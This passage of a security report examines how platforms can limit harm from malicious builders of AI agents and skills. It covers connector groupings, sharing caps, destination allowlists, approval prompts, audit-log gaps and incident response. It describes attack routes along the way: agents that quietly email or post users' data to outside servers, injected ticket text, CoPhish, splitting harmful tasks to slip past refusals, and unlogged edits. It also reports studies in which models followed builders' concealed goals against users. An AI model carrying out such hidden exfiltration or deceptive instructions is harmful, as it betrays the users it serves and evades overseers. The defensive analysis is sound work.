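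Some marketplaces, such as Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, don't store the skills they list. They send people to the author's files on GitHub, so whoever controls those files decides what users get. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills that led to seven GitHub addresses whose former owners had given them up. A stranger could have claimed the addresses and replaced the skills without touching the marketplace. People had downloaded one of these skills 2,032 times. The researchers reserved the account names to keep attackers out and told the marketplaces.

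ClawHub avoids this problem by distributing its own copies. A marketplace that keeps the reviewed copy can also treat every edit as a new submission and keep the old version available until the new one passes. Honest authors then have to wait for their corrections to be published, including urgent security fixes, so the marketplace needs a quick way to approve small changes.

Even a fixed copy can behave differently later if it depends on something outside the marketplace. A custom GPT may send data to a server that its builder can reprogram at any time. Of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, 118 downloaded and ran code from elsewhere. A reviewer would have seen the instruction to fetch the code, but the skill's author could change that code after the review. A marketplace can refuse skills that download and run outside code, although legitimate skills often need to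 install other software. If it allows these downloads, it has to rely on safeguards that work while the agent is running.

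## What limits the harm once a malicious agent is running?

Review misses some malicious agents, and a builder can share an agent by link without any review. Platforms therefore need safeguards that still work once people are using an agent. The most dependable ones restrict what any agent can reach or send, and only an administrator can change them. Safeguards that depend on the builder's cooperation, the user's attention or the model's judgement are weaker against a malicious builder.

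### Keeping connectors apart

Copilot Studio administrators can classify connectors as Business, Non-Business or Blocked. According to Microsoft's *Connector classification*, builders can only combine connectors from the same group, and they can't use blocked ones at all. If the administrator puts SharePoint in Business and Gmail in Non-Business, nobody can build an agent that uses both.

This rule checks combinations, which one-at-a-time approvals miss. The company with 12 sources and 8 destinations had allowed 96 pairs. Suppose it now divides them like this:

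| Group | Sources | Destinations | Allowed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| Non-Business | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 42 |

The other 54 pairs are no longer possible. If the inbox is in Business and outside web addresses are in Non-Business, the leaking summariser is no longer possible either, whatever its builder writes in the instructions.

Inside each group, though, every source can still reach every destination. If outgoing email is one of the three Business destinations, the summariser can email its copies out instead, and an agent that reads personnel files can do the same. The company needed only 15 of its 96 source-destination pairs. Even if all 15 fall inside the groups, the groups also allow 27 others, which may include the most damaging ones.

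Some sources and destinations cannot be separated this way. The Outlook connector both reads and sends mail, so it serves as both source and destination within a single group. An administrator also cannot move it to Blocked, because Microsoft exempts the connectors that its core office products depend on, including those for Teams and SharePoint.

The policy also stops honest builders from using pairs that cross between Business and Non-Business. For example, a purchasing agent couldn't read stock levels from a Business source and send orders to a supplier's system in Non-Business. The administrator could move the supplier's connector into Business, but then all nine sources there could reach it, and the number of allowed pairs would rise from 42 to 48. A separate environment, a workspace with its own policies and list of builders, would let the purchasing agent run without opening that path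 to everyone else.

By default, a new policy puts every connector in Non-Business, so it doesn't separate any connectors until an administrator moves some of them out. Connectors that builders make themselves need their own rule, because the organisation-wide default lets them be combined with connectors from either group.

Microsoft is replacing the Business and Non-Business groups with a list of allowed connectors because it didn't consider the groups effective for managing policy. According to Microsoft's *Advanced connector policies (preview)*, the new policies block everything the administrator hasn't approved, including connectors that Microsoft adds later. They can also block individual actions and, in some environments, even the exempt connectors.

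An allowlist, however, does not control which of the allowed sources and destinations an agent can combine. A company that needs all 12 sources and all 8 destinations would have to allow all 20, and without groups that would again permit all 96 source-destination pairs. Administrators can run both kinds of policy together, and the stricter setting then applies. If they choose the mode that uses only the new policies, Copilot Studio ignores the old groups even though they still appear in the settings.

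It isn't clear how many customers can use the new policies yet. Microsoft announced their general release in June 2026, but an updated customer notice, reposted by the IT company itelio, says Microsoft has disabled the feature and will announce a new date.

Microsoft's documentation is good evidence of what the groups forbid, but not of how much harm they prevent. Blueinfy's testers got email out despite their client's connector policies. However, Blueinfy doesn't say how the client had grouped its connectors, so a better grouping might have stopped them.

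### Fewer rights and fewer users

An agent can leak only what the account it runs under can read. Malicious builders usually gain more from their users' accounts than from their own, so forbidding agents to run on their builders' credentials does more to prevent careless leaks, such as an intern seeing a personnel ticket, than to stop deliberate theft.

Limiting which data the connection can reach reduces the harm in both cases. For example, a company could let agents read a shared support mailbox but not personal inboxes. The malicious summariser could then leak only support mail, but nobody could build a legitimate summariser for their own inbox.

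Limits on sharing reduce the number of people an agent can harm. In what Microsoft calls a managed environment, the administrator can forbid sharing with whole groups and cap the number of people who may use each agent. A sample script from Microsoft sets the cap at 20. With that cap, the summariser that 200 employees used would have reached 20 inboxes.

A cap on sharing does little against a thief who wants one particular inbox, such as the finance director's. Microsoft applies its sharing limits only when somebody shares an agent, so people who already have access keep it. The limits also cover only agents that require users to sign in, so an administrator needs a separate policy that forbids agents without a sign-in.

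Copilot Studio has such a policy, and Microsoft also lets administrators block skills, automatic triggers and individual publishing channels, including the demonstration page that CoPhish used. Builders can't publish agents that break a rule. Since early 2025 Microsoft has enforced these policies for every customer and no longer exempts any agents. But a customer's policy can't remove a page that an outsider has published from another tenant.

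The main drawback of a cap is that agents meant for everybody, such as the help-desk agent, need an exception, and somebody has to decide whether to grant it. But this gives the administrator a short list of widely shared agents to review carefully, which is much easier than reviewing every agent.

### Limiting where data can go

A destination allowlist names the addresses that agents may contact. The company that needs to write to three suppliers could permit only those three. If the leaking summariser's server isn't on the list, the summariser can't send the copy there.

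Microsoft's *Connector endpoint filtering (preview)* describes such a control for eight connectors, including those for web requests and databases. The administrator writes an ordered list of addresses to allow or deny, ending with a rule for all other addresses. That last rule is "allow" by default, so a list of approved suppliers' addresses blocks nothing until the administrator changes the rule to "deny". The filter checks only addresses fixed when the agent is built, so a company needs another safeguard for addresses chosen while the agent runs.

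Email is harder to restrict. The filter for SMTP, the standard way to send mail, checks which server sends a message, not who receives it. In its February post on common mistakes, Microsoft advises limiting email to approved domains or fixed recipients, and not letting the model choose the recipient. That protects an agent built in good faith from instructions planted in the text it reads, but a malicious builder would enter their own address as the fixed recipient unless the administrator controls the list. OpenAI's workspace-wide limits on what an action accepts are better suited to stopping a malicious builder.

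Even with a complete list, an agent can still reach the approved destinations. A malicious builder could send data to an accomplice at one of the three suppliers, or use an internal chat message to phish a colleague. The list also means that honest builders have to wait for an administrator to update it whenever the company takes on a new supplier.

Another kind of safeguard examines each action as it happens. In a January post, Microsoft (2026) says its Defender security software checks every tool call in Copilot Studio and allows or blocks it before it runs. Microsoft acknowledges that traditional controls have difficulty detecting harm an agent does within its permissions.

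Defender checks for prompt injection and for actions that depart from the agent's intended objective. A legitimate summarising agent departs from its objective if a stranger's email makes it contact an unknown server. But if the builder wrote the leak into the instructions, the agent is following its objective, so the check may find nothing unusual. The February post recommends this protection against two of the ten risks it lists, but gives no figures for how many attacks it catches or how many legitimate actions it blocks.

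### Why approval is weak when the builder writes the story

With human approval, an agent pauses before a consequential action, such as a payment, and asks someone to agree. Microsoft (2026) scheduled a feature for September that lets Copilot Studio builders require this for any tool. The user sees the proposed action and can approve it once, approve it for the rest of the session, or refuse. The pause doesn't depend on the agent's instructions, so planted text can't make the agent skip it.

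That makes it a good defence when the agent's builder is honest. If someone uses a support ticket to trick the help-desk agent into emailing the staff phone list, the employee who asked for a summary sees a request to send a file to a stranger and has good reason to refuse.

The builder controls this setting, so a malicious builder can leave the feature off. Even if an administrator could force it on, the user would still have to judge the request by what they know about the agent, and nearly all of that comes from the builder. Users can notice a request that conflicts with the agent's description, but a malicious builder can write the description to match the request. For example, if the description says that the agent keeps a copy of each summary in an archive, a request to send one to the "archive" looks like part of the agent's job.

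Session-wide approval weakens the check further because one click can cover many later actions. When an agent runs unattended, such as overnight, no user is there to approve its actions.

The platform can make approval stronger by giving the builder less control over it. It could generate the approval request from the action itself, showing the real recipient, the attachments, whether the recipient is outside the company, and who built the agent. For the riskiest actions, it could require approval from someone other than the user. For example, a finance manager who checks a payment against the invoice doesn't need to trust the agent's description.

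Approvals take little of honest users' time. If 200 employees each see five requests a day and spend six seconds on each, the company loses 100 minutes a day in total. The larger problem is that people who approve routine requests all day may stop reading them. Even an occasional alert often fails, as it did in the trial by Li and colleagues.

### Microsoft's ten risks, with a hostile builder

Microsoft's February post describes ten risky settings that its security researchers found in real organisations. Microsoft wrote the post with well-meaning builders in mind, and several of its remedies are warnings or advice. The last column of this table is an assessment of how well each remedy would work against a malicious builder.

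| Risk | Microsoft's main remedies | Against a malicious builder |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing with the whole organisation or large groups | Sharing limits, warnings | Limits reduce the number of victims; a warning does nothing |
| No sign-in | A policy that requires one, warnings | The policy works |
| Risky direct web requests | Connector policies, advice to builders | Blocking them works |
| Email that can carry data out | Connector policies, checks on each action, approval | Blocking the action works; the rest is uncertain |
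| Unused agents, actions and connections | Regular review of the inventory | Finds forgotten agents, not active ones |
| Use of the builder's credentials | A restriction on them, warnings | The restriction works, but the agent can use its users' accounts |
| Passwords or keys written into the agent | Secure storage, advice, checks before release | Mostly relies on the builder |
| Tools connected through MCP | Connector policies | Blocking unapproved tools works |
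| No instructions for the model | Advice, checks for hostile prompts | Hardly applies, since a malicious agent has instructions |
| Agents whose owner has left | Inventory and quarantine | Helps after the builder has gone |

A company that has followed all the advice may still be vulnerable to a malicious builder, because training and warnings work only on people who want to do the right thing. They are still worth having because they reduce the number of careless agents, which gives the security team fewer false leads when it looks for a malicious one.

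Microsoft has been moving some of these decisions from builders to administrators. A notice that itelio reposted gave 2 September 2026 as the release date for central policies on how agents sign users in and who can access the agents. Administrators can use these policies to set the rule once for a whole group of environments, so builders can't misconfigure or abuse the setting.

### Will the model refuse the builder?

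The model might refuse to carry out a malicious builder's instructions. Unlike the policies above, this safeguard could respond to the agent's purpose as well as its connectors.

The companies that make the models publish rules for how the models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates fixed rules, which are mostly prohibitions, from defaults that users or developers may override. It gives every instruction a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. Under the fixed rules, for example, the model should refuse to help make a bomb, whoever asks. The rule against abuse is a default, so a user who asks for a humorous insult should generally get one. OpenAI keeps the fixed set small to leave developers as much control as it considers safe.

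Anthropic trains its Claude models using a comparable document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026). It covers three parties whose wishes Claude has to weigh: Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on Claude, and the users. A builder who writes instructions for Claude is therefore only one of the parties the model has to consider. Anthropic can issue further guidelines on matters such as cybersecurity requests, but they should never conflict with the constitution.

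Under either document, the model first has to recognise that an instruction is harmful. An instruction to ask users for their passwords is suspicious in almost any agent, but an honest company may use "Send a copy of each summary to this address" to keep records. The model usually can't tell who owns the address or whether the users have agreed, so it is better able to stop an agent that openly defrauds people than one that quietly copies data.

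Current models will follow some builders' instructions that work against the user. Some of the closest evidence comes from the 2026 persuasion trials. Salvi and colleagues told models to promote sponsored books, and the models did so even when told to hide that aim. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's GPT-5.6 chatbot argued for a campaign under instructions to conceal its goal.

These trials don't show how often a model would refuse a builder who wanted to steal email. The researchers needed agents that worked and weren't counting refusals, and selling someone an e-book is much milder than theft. Tests with malicious users do measure refusals. In those by Kothamasu and colleagues, most agents usually refused openly harmful tasks but seldom refused the same tasks when they were split into pieces. A builder can likewise give an agent instructions that never mention the harm.

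A company can measure this on its own platform by putting malicious instructions where an agent's builder would write them and counting how many runs cause harm. It needs to repeat the test whenever the model changes, because Xie and colleagues found that newer models aren't always safer.

Stricter refusals can also block legitimate agents, such as one that writes fake phishing emails for a security team's staff training. Builders can ask an administrator to change a connector policy, but they usually can't get an exception to a model's training.

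### What Copilot Studio didn't record

Logs can help a security team find and stop a malicious agent sooner, though they don't prevent the first leak. An agent that runs every five minutes, like the one in the AgentForger test, runs at most 288 times if the team stops it within a day, compared with 2,016 times if the team takes a week.

Logs help only if they contain the right events. While working on CoPhish in August 2025, the researchers behind Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) noticed that some changes to agents left no record, although Microsoft's documentation said that they would. They made a test agent, changed its settings and waited 24 hours for the logs to arrive. Four kinds of change were missing:

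- changing how users sign in, including removing the sign-in altogether
- changing the agent's detailed activity logging, which can include its conversations
- sharing the agent with more people
- publishing a new version.

Someone with permission to edit an agent could therefore have made it public and used it to take data out, leaving the security team almost no evidence to investigate. Microsoft's usual record of conversations wouldn't have helped, because it requires a signed-in user.

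Datadog Security Labs reported the problem on 2 September 2025. Microsoft rated it "important" and fixed it by 5 October, and a retest that month found all four events in the logs. In November, the events for sign-in and for activity logging were missing again. Microsoft prepared another fix for January, after which one of the two sometimes appeared. On 2 March 2026, Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault. When Datadog Security Labs published its findings eight days later, it still couldn't get either event to appear consistently.

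One possible explanation is that the platform records some changes under the wrong name. In an undated post on Microsoft's user forum, *Copilot Studio Auditing*, a customer reports that when they changed an agent's sign-in settings in a test, the log recorded a changed icon. The customer also thought that changes to instructions, tools and knowledge all appeared under one general name. If so, the log would show that somebody had edited an agent, but not whether they had fixed a typo or added an outside address. One person's test is weak evidence, but it is consistent with what Datadog Security Labs saw.

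Each company can check its own logs by having an administrator make each important change to a test agent and see whether the right event appears, and how soon. This adds no work for honest builders. Timing matters because a team that has promised to notice a leak within a day can't rely on log entries that may take a day to arrive. Datadog Security Labs also suggests looking for unusually large numbers of share and publish events, and using general sign-in records to see who was working in Copilot Studio while the more specific events were missing.

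### Finding the agent and shutting it down

A security team may first learn of a malicious agent from a puzzled user or an unfamiliar address in its network records, and then has to find the agent among thousands of others. Since June 2026, a preview of Microsoft's inventory has listed the connectors that each Copilot Studio or Agent Builder agent uses and what it does with them. The team can search the inventory for every agent that both reads mail and makes web requests. Microsoft also supplies ready-made searches for its ten risks, including one for agents that email outside addresses. Both kinds of search will also return legitimate agents, so someone has to read the configurations.

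If an agent's builder may be malicious, it is safer to quarantine the agent before talking to its owner. Microsoft's post advises the team to ask the owner whether the behaviour is intentional before changing any settings, which is sensible when the likely cause is carelessness. But the question would warn a malicious builder, who could edit or delete the agent before anyone has looked at it. Quarantine stops the agent from running but keeps it available for review, whereas deleting it could destroy the evidence. An honest builder would lose the use of their agent for a while.

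If the team knows which connector is leaking data but not which agent is responsible, it can block the connector for everyone. According to Microsoft's *Data policies*, the platform then suspends every agent that breaks the new rule and disables the saved connections. This usually takes less than an hour, but can take up to 24 hours in organisations with very large numbers of agents and apps. The agent on a five-minute schedule would run about 12 more times in an hour, or 288 in 24 hours. Legitimate agents that use the connector stop too, so this measure is best kept for serious leaks. Tightening the sharing limits wouldn't help, because current users would keep their access.

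None of this works on an agent in somebody else's tenant. After an attack like CoPhish, the victim's company has to revoke both the consent its employee gave and the access that came with it.

Stopping the agent doesn't undo everything it set up. Copilot Studio saves credentials as connections in the environment that hosts the agent. The team should remove these connections as well as the agent, and replace any passwords or keys the builder wrote into it. The team should also check the builder's other agents and anyone else who could edit this one. Agents can keep running after their owner's account has closed, so dismissing the builder isn't enough.

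The team also has to work out whose data the agent took. The configuration shows where the data went, and the activity records, if they are complete, show who used the agent and what it read. Anyone who typed a password into the agent needs to change it. The administrator can't control data that has reached an outside server, and the company may have to notify the people whose data was taken.

Finally, the team should find out which permitted settings made the leak possible, change them, and rebuild the agent in a test environment to confirm that it no longer works.
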